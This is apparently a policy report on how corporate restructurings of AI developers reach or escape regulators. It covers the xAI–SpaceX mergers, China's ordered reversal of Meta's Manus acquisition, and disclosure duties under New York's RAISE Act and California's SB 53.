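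The structure of the deal took longer to emerge. On 3 February, the day after the mergers took effect, xAI's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, still wrote in *S&C Advises xAI in Acquisition by SpaceX in Historic $250 Billion Deal* (2026) that xAI "has agreed to be acquired". Three days later, The Star's *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) described xAI's place as a subsidiary, citing sources who asked for anonymity because the details were not public.

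In late March, TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) still called all information about the structure "necessarily indirect or speculative". The post described a reverse triangular merger, in which the buyer's shell company merges into the target and the target survives. This description fits the first merger but leaves out the second, in which the target did not survive.

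The agreement itself became public on 20 May, when SpaceX published its registration statement. SpaceX had filed confidentially with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, on 1 April, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The SEC may therefore have known the structure seven weeks before the public did, but its job is to protect investors.

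Outsiders would probably have learned much more before the merger closed if both companies had been publicly traded. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) cites the columnist Matt Levine's observation that a merger of two public companies controlled by Musk would ordinarily involve an independent committee, opinions on whether the price was fair, a shareholder vote and full disclosure of the boards' deliberations. The private deal did require votes by both companies' shareholders, but xAI's board had one director.

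#### Which authorities the parties expected to deal with

In the merger agreement, SpaceX and xAI both stated that the deal needed no government filing or approval, with some exceptions. The exceptions, which do not include AI safety law, were Nevada's articles of merger, competition and foreign investment rules, federal and state securities laws, contracts with government bodies, and any notice to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors that handle classified information.

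The list is good evidence of what the companies' lawyers thought the law required in January 2026, but weaker evidence of what anyone filed. It includes only rules that might apply, and each company could record exceptions in a separate disclosure letter. Neither company answered BetaNews's questions about a possible review by the US committee on foreign investment.

The closing conditions included shareholder approval and that no law or court order blocked the deal, but not clearance by a named agency. The timetable left authorities very little time to react. If xAI had been under a 21-day notice duty like OpenAI's, it would have had to notify California by about 10 January.

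### Debts and legal liabilities

xAI came with large debts and legal trouble. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described billions of dollars of debt and mounting scrutiny from regulators after Grok spread sexualised images. Keeping xAI as a subsidiary meant that its debts, liabilities and contracts stayed separate from SpaceX's, according to The Star's sources. The structure also avoided triggering the repayment of billions of dollars of debt, as Finance News Network's *SpaceX’s xAI Acquisition Avoids Debt, Taxes* reported.

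Gary Simon, a merger lawyer quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *Gary Simon Discusses with Reuters Triangular Merger of SpaceX and xAI*, said that when a target becomes the buyer's subsidiary, its earlier liabilities do not necessarily become the parent's. The second merger does not change this, because a surviving company ordinarily takes on the obligations of the company that merged into it. X.AI Holdings LLC would therefore have taken on the corporation's debts, and SpaceX would not have owed them as the LLC's owner.

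A parent can give up some of this protection by guaranteeing its subsidiary's contracts. According to KFGO, subsidiaries of the investment firm Valor Equity Partners signed three leases of AI infrastructure with xAI, worth about $20.2 billion, and "SpaceX or affiliates" guaranteed all of them. A report carried by MEXC puts payments under the arrangements at $857 million in the first two months of 2026, almost as much as in the whole of 2025, and names the guarantor as SpaceX "or one of its subsidiaries". Since xAI's companies are now subsidiaries of SpaceX, that wording leaves it unclear how much of the risk SpaceX itself carries.

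An AI safety regulator would have no guarantee unless a statute or settlement provided one. If it fined an xAI company, it would normally have to collect from that company. SpaceX's AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The segment is an accounting category rather than a legal entity, but its losses suggest xAI might struggle to pay a large penalty without money from its parent.

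### An announced dissolution

On 6 May 2026 Musk wrote on X that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company, so it will just be SpaceXAI". Bernama's *Musk Says XAI To No Longer Operate As Separate Company* (2026) reported that xAI's website used the new name the same day to announce an agreement giving its rival Anthropic access to a data centre.

It is unclear whether the dissolution has happened. SpaceX's prospectus of 3 June, four weeks after the post, still defined xAI as X.AI Holdings LLC and its subsidiaries. *xAI Is Now Officially Known As SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported that the company's X account announced SpaceXAI as its official name in early July. *Elon Musk liquidated xAI and created SpaceXAI* (dev.ua) reported that xAI had ceased to exist as a legal entity, but a new brand and logo do not prove that.

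LASST's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a page updated on 7 July, is weak evidence in the other direction. It still listed a company called xAI LLC as the plaintiff in a lawsuit against California, but courts often keep a case's original title after a party changes its name or merges. In October, Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

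The difference between a rebranding and a dissolution matters to a regulator because a company can change its brand without moving any assets. If X.AI Holdings LLC and its subsidiaries merged into SpaceX, however, SpaceX would own the weights, take over the contracts, employ the safety staff and become directly liable for xAI's debts. It would lose the protection that the February structure had given it, which is a reason to doubt that it completed a full dissolution quickly.

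### Who stands behind the safety framework

xAI has published a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits risks from its models. California now requires such a document from large frontier developers. The name on the cover does not identify the entity responsible, because xAI Corp., xAI LLC, X.AI Holdings Corp. and X.AI Holdings LLC have all been "xAI" at some point.

xAI LLC brought the California lawsuit, which challenges a statute requiring developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. This suggests that xAI LLC considers itself a developer. If it also issued the safety framework, and was a subsidiary of X.AI Holdings Corp., the framework's commitments stayed with it after the SpaceX merger. But the merger changed who had the power to replace its managers or cut its safety budget.

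If X.AI Holdings Corp. issued the framework, the company that made those promises ceased to exist in the merger. X.AI Holdings LLC would ordinarily inherit its legal obligations, but it is less certain that a voluntary policy counts as one. The earlier loss of benefit-corporation status doesn't raise this problem, because the company's duties changed but the company continued to exist. A full dissolution would raise the problem again, because SpaceX would have to adopt the framework or write its own.

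None of the nine articles in SpaceX's merger agreement is about model weights or safety policy. The agreement does not show which entity held the framework, whether anyone planned to reissue it, or whether any authority would be told who was now responsible for it. These points also remain open for the X merger and the announced dissolution.

### Company registers as a source of notice

US states keep registers of companies formed or doing business there. SpaceX's entry with the California Secretary of State gives its name, state of formation, addresses, officers and directors. The Kentucky Secretary of State's *Annual Report* (2024) for SpaceX contains similar details and the name of an agent who can receive legal papers. Neither is designed to record who owns a model's weights, who rents its chips or who employs its safety team.

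Even basic facts in state company records need checking. The Kentucky report lists SpaceX's principal office in Hawthorne, California, while California's register lists it in Brownsville, Texas. An authority that used registers to detect a move of headquarters could therefore get a different answer in each state. The Kentucky report also gives SpaceX's formation date as 2020, although Musk launched the company in 2002, perhaps because SpaceX registered in Kentucky in 2020.

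Company registers are better at recording changes of legal form. Nevada's register recorded the end of xAI's benefit-corporation status and both steps of the SpaceX merger without delay. The change from corporation to LLC also made ownership easier to see. The public record now listed SpaceX as managing member, whereas an entry like California's lists a corporation's officers and directors but not its shareholders. An authority would still need to know which entities to watch and check their entries regularly. If one existing company assigned model weights to another, they would not need to file articles of merger, so the register could remain unchanged.

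### Securities filings as a source of notice

Securities filings contain far more than registers do, but a private company can go years without making a public one. SpaceX published its registration statement nearly 14 months after the X merger. The company's shares began trading on 12 June, according to its *Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), and it must now report regularly to investors.

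A safety regulator can learn a good deal about compute from these filings. The prospectus gives the locations of the Colossus data centres in Tennessee and Mississippi, and the registration statement revealed the lease guarantees. It also disclosed legal and regulatory risks around Grok, according to MLex's *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*.

The same filings give less detail about which company inside the group holds what. SpaceX's glossary calls Grok "our family of frontier models", and "our" again means the group as a whole. That is adequate for an investor buying a share of the whole group, but it does not identify which company owns the weights. SpaceX also recast its accounts for earlier periods as if xAI and X had already been part of the group. The notes explain this, but the main figures do not show when each business joined.

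Listing will speed up some disclosures, because US public companies generally have four business days to report certain major events on Form 8-K. However, the form's item on completed acquisitions and sales exempts transactions between a company and its wholly owned subsidiaries, or between two such subsidiaries. If X.AI Holdings LLC assigned Grok's weights to SpaceX, that item would not require a report, and the group's consolidated assets would not change.

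## Manus's move from Beijing to Singapore and China's reversal of its sale

In April 2026 China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the AI company Manus. The deal had closed about four months earlier, so Chinese regulators had to reverse it rather than block it. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little human help. Its founders built the business in China and moved it to Singapore in mid-2025, about six months before they sold it.

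### The companies and the move

Xiao Hong set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022, and its engineers developed an early version of Manus, according to a chronology on the legal directory Chambers. In 2023 the founders built an offshore structure. *China rejects foreign acquisition of an AI agent project* (Zhou and Dong, 2026), by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, describes this structure using company records and press reports. A Hong Kong company held a second Beijing company, which developed and ran the product. A new Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., handled business abroad. Press reports also mention a Cayman Islands holding company that took in investors' money, but its name remains unconfirmed.

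Manus launched in March 2025, and within about two months the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it. Manus then moved its headquarters to Singapore. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* dates the move to June, while Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) dates it to July.

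Accounts differ on how many employees relocated. According to the Chambers chronology, most of the China-based employees did. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, reported that Manus drastically cut its team in China, kept only core technical staff and stopped operating there. By December 2025 Manus said it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. The Chinese companies continued to exist after their staff had gone, so they would still have appeared in the company register.

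### The sale and the order

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which press estimates put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Caixin reported that Meta completed the deal by the end of December, leaving regulators at most a few days between the announcement and the closing.

China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would assess whether the acquisition complied with laws on export control, technology transfer, overseas investment, cross-border data and mergers. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

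In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being. The report described this as guidance, though some later accounts call it an exit ban. On 2 April the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The restriction, whatever its form, has ended. Both co-founders appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September, according to *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*, an AFP report published by Boursorama.

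The order came on 27 April, 119 days after the announcement, from an office of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. The office reviews foreign investment for risks to national security. CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026) reports that the office prohibited the acquisition and required the parties to cancel it. According to Trivium China, Beijing had never publicly used this review mechanism before. The office gave no reasons in its notice, and Chinese law allows no appeal.

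### Whether Manus had to report the move

None of the rules that Chinese officials cited requires a company to give notice simply because it is relocating, but several cover things it may do while relocating, such as sending technology or data abroad.

| Rules | What requires a filing or licence | Did the 2025 move qualify? | Role in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment security review | A foreign investor takes control of a Chinese business in a sensitive sector | No, according to Zhou and Dong, because Manus's controller was still Chinese | Basis of the April order |
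| Overseas investment | A Chinese investor puts money, shares or technology into a foreign company | Yes, if a Beijing company contributed any of these | The ministry listed it for assessment |
| Technology export | A company sends technology on the restricted list abroad | Yes, if Manus's technology was on the list | The ministry listed it for assessment |
| Data export | A company sends certain important or personal data abroad | Yes, if Manus sent such data | The ministry listed it for assessment |

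Zhou and Dong, more definite than the table, write that Manus skipped overseas investment registration, technology export licensing and the security assessment for data exports. But no Chinese authority has published a finding that Manus broke any of these rules, and the export list covers technologies such as speech recognition and AI interaction interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. According to the AI-generated digest of Caixin's report, Zhan Kai, a lawyer at Yuanda Partners, thought that other parts of the product might be on the list and that moving code to Singapore could lead regulators to get involved.

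Zhou and Dong use the skipped filings to explain how China could block a sale between an American buyer and a Singaporean company. They argue that because the assets left China without approval, those assets remained the property of a Chinese enterprise, and Meta's purchase was an indirect foreign investment in China. On this argument, notifying the government would also have protected Manus, because if officials had approved the transfer in 2025, they could hardly have claimed a few months later that the technology had never left.

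The Chambers article offers a different explanation, under which approval might not have helped. The order refers to the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than shares in a particular company, so the NDRC may have treated the product, team and technology as the same project, whichever company held them. Both explanations are inferences, because the NDRC has not published its reasoning.

The rules on the sale itself are clearer. Kenneth Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) explains that the parties must file before a foreign investor takes control of a business in a field such as key technologies. It is not public whether Meta or Manus filed. If they believed that the rule did not apply to a company in Singapore, their position was reasonable in December, when it was unclear whether Beijing would assert authority over the deal (The Straits Times, *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by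 splitting operations, data*). Meta's claim of full compliance depends on whether Beijing had that authority. The NDRC has decided that it did, and no Chinese court can review the decision.

### The cost of reversing a finished deal

Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September 2026, 127 days after the order and about eight months after the sale. Some parts of the separation went better than others.

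Manus's staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and Meta's employees had been using Manus for internal projects. At the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems. It told its employees to move their projects onto Meta's systems and not to start new ones on Manus.

Undoing the sale also affected users. On 11 August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since 29 December, the day of the sale, and gave them until 23 August to back it up, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements in "specific parts of the world", which it did not name. Some users also lost access temporarily.

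The money was harder to return because Manus's investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, had already received their proceeds. The founders considered raising about $1 billion towards a buyback. By July Tencent and other original investors were planning to buy Manus back for at least $2 billion, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Become Manus’ Largest Shareholder Amid Beijing’s Order* (2026). On 8 October Manus's parent announced that it had raised more than $500 million from Tencent and others. Earlier press reports had valued the company at $4 billion, about twice what Meta paid. It is unclear how much Meta has recovered, but the founders and early investors may well have made a net gain.

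An order to reverse a sale cannot fully return the knowledge a buyer has gained. Meta's engineers had about five months between the purchase and the June separation to study how Manus worked. There is no public evidence that Meta copied anything, but Chinese officials would have no simple way to confirm that it had not, and this problem would be worse with model weights.

China regained a say over who owned Manus, but the reversal did not bring the company's headquarters back to Beijing. AFP still described Manus as based in Singapore in October, although the company was by then hiring teams to make products for the Chinese market.

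#### What earlier notice could have changed

If Manus had been obliged to notify the NDRC in June 2025, before it moved, officials could have asked which company owned the code, which engineers were leaving and whether any of the technology needed an export licence. They could also have sought a promise that Manus would consult them before selling to a foreign buyer. Meta would then have known about the promise before it paid, when there would have been no shared offices or data to separate and no purchase price to return.

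Regulators would also have had time for a thorough examination before Meta's purchase. A foreign investment security review can run through stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, about five months in all, so a full review starting on 1 July 2025 would have finished by early December.

However, officials might well have allowed Manus's move to Singapore. The security review did not apply to it, and the founders still controlled the company. Kenneth Zhou describes offshore restructuring as common among Chinese start-ups. The later sale to an American technology giant made the move alarming, and nobody is known to have planned that sale in June 2025.

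Notice of the sale might therefore have been more useful than notice of the move. The commerce ministry announced its assessment ten days after Manus announced the deal. If Meta had been required to wait 21 days before closing, the period in OpenAI's agreement with California, the ministry could have intervened while the two companies were still separate. Kenneth Zhou similarly advises future buyers to assess whether a filing is needed before they sign, and certainly before they close.

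China could act late because it still had leverage over the people and companies involved. The founders were Chinese, their original companies still existed in China, and Tencent was among the investors who could fund a buyback. Few AI safety regulators could rely on similar leverage over a developer that had moved abroad.

### What Beijing wanted to keep

Chinese lawyers attribute the order to concern about losing technology, data and skilled people to a rival. Zhou and Dong emphasise that Meta, an American competitor, owned large social networks but lacked an agent that could work across them, which the purchase would have supplied. Kenneth Zhou also suspects that officials saw the Singapore move as an attempt to evade Chinese regulation. Neither account mentions concern that Manus's agents were dangerous.

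The case offers limited lessons for AI safety. Manus is known for its agent, not for training frontier models, so the case did not involve the transfer of a frontier model's weights. There are also no reports of a safety team losing its authority in the move or the sale. A regulator concerned about model weights or safety teams would have needed different information than the NDRC did, and might not have objected to Meta as the new owner.

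### New rules on moving technology and staff

China's cabinet, the State Council, adopted a regulation on overseas investment on 17 April 2026, ten days before the Manus order. The regulation took effect on 1 July. Some observers linked it to Manus, but neither the text nor the official explanation mentions the case. Officials said drafting had taken more than a year, according to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*. Manus may have added urgency, but it can't have been the original reason for the regulation.

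Article 13 bars investors from transferring restricted technology abroad without authorisation, whether by exporting it, posting technical staff overseas, giving remote guidance or running training courses. The Nation's *Beijing's power to reverse overseas tech deals unnerves foreign investors* describes this as a ban on moving technical staff in sensitive industries without approval. In Geopolitechs' unofficial translation, the rule is narrower and applies only when restricted technology is transferred. A company could apparently send an engineer to Singapore without permission if nothing the engineer knew was on the restricted list.

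Article 15 provides for security review of overseas investments and of transfers of related assets. This could cover moves like Manus's, which the older review did not because it applied only to foreign investors entering China. When Mayer Brown (2026) examined the regulation in June, detailed rules on the new review's scope, procedure and thresholds had not yet been issued. The Straits Times' *China tightens outbound investment rules with eye on security* reports that investors who make prohibited investments face orders to dispose of assets and fines of up to 1% of the amount invested. The fine on a $2 billion investment would be at most $20 million, so the order to dispose of assets is the greater deterrent.

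The NDRC followed with measures that took effect on 1 December 2026. These come closest to a duty of prior notice for corporate moves:

- A Chinese investor that puts money or assets directly into a non-sensitive foreign business must generally file with the authorities first.
- If it invests through a foreign company it already controls, it must report at least 10 working days beforehand.
- "Investors" now expressly include individuals resident in China as well as companies.

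The 10-day report is due whatever the amount (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *NDRC Publishes New ODI Administrative Measures*, 2026). The previous rules set a threshold of $300 million (Singh, *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology outflows*). The NDRC shortened the reporting period from 20 working days in its draft to 10 in the final version.

If a start-up repeated Manus's move today, its Beijing company would probably have to file before it contributed its software to a Singapore company. If the Singapore company were already under Chinese control and then funded an office in Tokyo, the 10-day report would probably apply. If the engineers instead resigned in Beijing and signed new contracts in Singapore, nobody would have contributed money or assets, so the investment measures might not require a report. Officials would then have to rely on the export rules or direct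 limits on travel. Semafor's *China tightens rules on outbound investment* noted reports that Beijing was restricting foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek.

China's securities regulator is also tightening its treatment of "red chip" companies, which are incorporated abroad but do business mainly in China, and this has begun to affect how investors plan their exits, according to the law firm Withers. Founders therefore have a commercial reason to move their holding companies back to China, in addition to the risk of an order like the one against Meta. Moving back requires another restructuring, in which ownership of the company's technology may change hands again.

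On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft export control list that would add 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reported. One threshold is 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Running such a model abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own foreign data centres could qualify for an automatic licence. Open-source technology would be exempt, which matters because many Chinese developers publish their weights.

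Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. A separate duty to register some technology transfers in advance has applied since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). If the ministries adopt the list, a developer that sent restricted weights from Beijing to its own Singapore subsidiary would presumably need a licence, even though the ultimate owner stayed the same. A transfer between two subsidiaries inside China would remain outside the export rules because it would not cross a border. The commerce ministry says the list is meant, among other aims, to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Chinese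 officials could therefore use licence applications to learn who would manage a model's risks after the move, if they chose to ask.

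## What New York, California and EU law require AI developers to report

From 1 January 2027, a large AI developer operating in New York will have to renew a filing with the state whenever a frontier model changes owner. California and the European Union have no such rule. Officials there can learn of a restructuring mainly when it leads a developer to rewrite its safety policy or when the officials ask about it.

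### New York's disclosure statement

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, as the law firm Davis Polk explained. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments aligned the law with California's and gave broad powers to New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. A new office in the department, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), administers the law.

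New York's law only partly matches California's. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), called some of New York's provisions "a marked departure". Section 1428, which creates the disclosure statement, matters most for restructurings, and California has no equivalent.

Section 1428 applies to large frontier developers. The amending bill, as published by the New York State Senate, defines these as developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, counting their affiliates. Under the version that will apply from January, given in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), these developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, and they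 must pay a share of DIGIT's running costs. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that a company based elsewhere can be covered, because headquarters location alone does not decide coverage.

The statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- a list of its larger owners;
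- the names and details of three people who can answer official inquiries.

A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the frontier model changes owner or any information in the last statement changes materially.

Many restructurings would change that information. Moving headquarters changes an address, and a merger usually changes the list of owners. xAI's two name changes in 2026 would probably have required renewals, since the statement must list every name the developer uses. A developer therefore has a clearer duty to notify New York when it changes its name than when it closes its safety team.

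#### When a model changes owner

The rule on model ownership makes no exception for transfers between affiliates. In the earlier hypothetical, if Model Company assigned its weights to its sister company, New Company, the model would have a new owner and Model Company would have to renew its statement. OpenAI's memorandum with California would not require notice of the same transfer.

However, the renewed statement might not mention the transfer, because none of the four required items concerns the developer's models or who owns them. Model Company could submit the same names, addresses, shareholders and contacts as before, and DIGIT would learn only that the company had renewed early. DIGIT can fix this without new legislation, because section 1428 lets it prescribe the form and demand further information. Requiring developers to state on the form why they are renewing and who now owns the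 model would be enough.

New Company's duties are also unclear. The Act defines a frontier developer by who trained the model, so Model Company remains one after giving the weights away, but New Company has not trained a model. Further training by New Company would not obviously change this. New York counts compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward the threshold for a frontier model, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute.

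The penalty clause is wider than the duty. It applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure, which could include New Company. But the Act never defines a large frontier model, so the clause may be careless drafting. DIGIT could also treat the two sister companies as a single developer by relying on the Act's definition of a person, which includes a "group of persons acting in concert". This seems reasonable where one parent directs both, but it would be harder to apply to an outside buyer that had no further dealings with the seller.

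#### Licences, compute and safety staff

Section 1428 does not define ownership of a model. A developer could give another firm a permanent, exclusive licence to run and modify the weights while keeping legal title. DIGIT might argue that such a licence amounts to a transfer. An ordinary licence would not be a transfer, and neither would copying the weights onto a sister company's servers if the developer kept title.

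Some mergers raise the same uncertainty. If the xAI corporation that disappeared in the SpaceX merger had owned Grok's weights, they would have passed to its successor. If a subsidiary had owned them, their owner would not have changed. Under New York's rule, an official could have avoided determining which company owned the weights, because the change to SpaceX as the new owner would probably have required a renewal anyway.

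The statement does not have to cover compute or safety staff. A developer could sell all its data centres, or move every safety researcher to a contractor, without changing the statement. The only employees the developer has to name are the three contacts, who need not work on safety.

#### The 5% and 50% lists

A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who held that much of it or its predecessors at any time in the previous five years. For a company with a history like xAI's, the second list could help DIGIT trace the business back through companies that no longer exist.

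If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50%. Most listed companies have no owner with a stake that large, so many of these lists will be empty. One reasonable explanation for the higher threshold is that US securities law already makes most holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares report their stakes publicly. With a lower threshold, New York would often be collecting information that it could look up.

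But the higher threshold could leave out the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI Group through its Class N shares but received only about a quarter of the ordinary shares. While OpenAI Group is private, the Foundation belongs on New York's 5% list of owners. After a stock market listing, it would stay on the list only if "interest" includes control of the board, not just a share of the equity, and the Act does not define the word.

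The two thresholds can also overlap, because the lower one applies if the developer *or* its ultimate parent is private, and the higher one applies if either is public. Both seem to apply to xAI's holding company, which is a private subsidiary of the now publicly traded SpaceX. It would be cautious to file both lists.

#### Deadlines, forms and the public register

DIGIT opened its RAISE Portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register through it by 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The office is still small. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, was appointed in September to oversee the Act's implementation. The portal requires a login, so the public cannot check whether its form has a question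 about model ownership.

Section 1428 does not specify how many days a developer has to file an early renewal. National Law Review's guide, written after the portal opened, repeats the statutory triggers without adding a deadline. The department has given a specific deadline for another filing, the summary of risks from models that a developer uses internally, which is due within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

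The law sets no deadline for renewing the statement. A developer may operate only with a *current* statement, and a statement arguably stops being current when the model changes owner, so a strict reading would require renewal the same day. A more lenient official might allow a few weeks. Either way, the notice comes after the transfer.

DIGIT could set a renewal deadline by regulation, since the Act lets it adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A deadline of, say, ten days should be uncontroversial. Requiring notice *before* a transfer would be easier to challenge, because the legislature tied the renewal to a change that has already happened.

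The Act requires DIGIT to publish a list of the developers that have filed. It bars DIGIT from publishing their contact details, which suggests that DIGIT may publish other parts of the statement, such as who owns the developer, though the Act does not require this. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-risk assessments from New York's freedom of information law, but not disclosure statements. A journalist could therefore request one, although that law's general protections for trade secrets and other sensitive material might still apply. Bot Mutiny noted in November that the state had not named any company that had registered.

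#### What a missed renewal costs

After giving notice and holding a hearing, DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or to correct false information. It can also collect any unpaid share of its costs.

A full year's delay would cost $365,000. That is 0.073% of annual revenue for a developer and affiliates at the duty's $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. If a developer transferred a model the day after filing and did not report it until its next regular renewal two years later, it would owe about $730,000, a minor expense compared with the legal and tax costs of a large restructuring.

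New York's attorney general may be able to seek more than the daily penalty. She can sue a large frontier developer that fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to file a disclosure statement could count, because filing one through a portal looks like transmitting a document, and section 1428 expressly allows for other penalties under the Act. However, National Law Review treats the daily penalty and the attorney general's penalties as distinct provisions, and no court has considered whether they overlap.

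The bigger difficulty is that New York can penalize a company only if someone notices the transfer. The daily penalty is too small to persuade a company to report a transfer if it expects to go unnoticed. The state has begun to prepare for enforcement. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, and the state may act against companies that fail to register. A spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

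### California's affiliates and safety frameworks

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. As enacted in 2025, it has no register of developers, no list of owners and no filing when a model changes hands. In November 2026, developers still had the original 15 days to report a serious incident, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

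#### How affiliates count

SB 53 uses the same $500 million test as New York and also counts the revenue of affiliates, including those linked to the developer only through intermediate companies.

Suppose Model Company earned $300 million last year, and its sister Chip Company earned $250 million by renting spare chips to outside customers. Together they earned $550 million, so Model Company is a large frontier developer even though its own revenue is well below the threshold. The rule helps prevent a group from avoiding the developer's duties by splitting its revenue among subsidiaries. But it does not extend those duties to Chip Company, which has trained no model and so need not publish or report anything.

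A spin-off can mean that the developer no longer counts as large. If Parent distributes Chip Company's shares to Parent's shareholders, and they are too scattered for anyone to control both companies, Chip Company's revenue will eventually stop counting toward Model Company's total. SB 53 does not specify the date on which two companies must be affiliates. It is probably best read as keeping Model Company large until the end of the year of the spin-off, because the test concerns what the developer and its affiliates earned together in the previous year. Model Company would fall below the threshold the following January, when the total would be about $300 million of its own revenue plus at most a few months of Chip Company's.

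Model Company would then no longer have to publish a safety framework, send the state quarterly summaries of internal risks or, in New York, file a disclosure statement. Neither law requires it to announce that it has left the category. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish a basic report when it released a new frontier model. A spin-off could therefore reduce the information both states receive about an unchanged model, even if no weights or safety staff moved.

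Conversely, a small company that has trained a frontier model may become a large frontier developer when a wealthy buyer takes control of it, even if its own sales do not grow.

#### When a developer must publish a changed framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its published safety framework, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material modification, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

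New York has the same 30-day rule. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' required frameworks as identical, which is slightly too strong. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The topics are almost the same, and include the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows its framework, the topic most likely to be affected when safety responsibility moves.

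Neither law lists a transfer of safety responsibility as a material modification, so whether it counts depends on what the developer's framework says. Suppose Model Company's framework gives its own safety committee the final decision on every release, and Parent then takes over that decision. Model Company would have to correct the framework's account of who can stop a release, and that change is important enough that it should count as material. If the framework refers only to "review by senior leadership", Model Company could leave it unchanged, because Parent's executives also fit that description.

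This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because naming the responsible company, committee and officer commits them to publishing any change to these, while general terms leave them free to reorganise. New York requires detail, which gives its officials some basis for rejecting a vague framework. California officials could make a similar argument from the requirement to describe governance practices, but the wording of the state's law supports it less strongly.

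Moving safety staff is even less likely to require a new version of the framework. If the whole team moved to a sister company and kept doing the same assessments under a services contract, the framework could remain accurate. If the assessments stopped, Model Company would be breaking its own framework. Both states can punish it for failing to do the work, but that does not oblige it to report that the staff have left.

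The rules on model weights have a similar gap. A framework must cover the security of unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer, including by insiders, but a board-approved transfer within a corporate group is authorised. Neither New York nor California treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident unless it leads to death or bodily injury, so an orderly transfer to a new owner does not count as one.

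A developer also gives the 30-day notice to the public, by posting the new framework on its website, and SB 53 does not require it to send the state a copy. Someone has to compare the versions to find out that, for example, a committee has moved to another company. The required justification should make such changes easier to find, although a developer may redact trade secrets and some security information if it describes what it removed and why.

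California's Office of Emergency Services receives quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use of models, which might mention a reorganisation but don't have to. Regulators might also learn of one from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general. But this protection applies only against frontier developers, so a researcher who moved to a sister company that had not trained a model might lose it.

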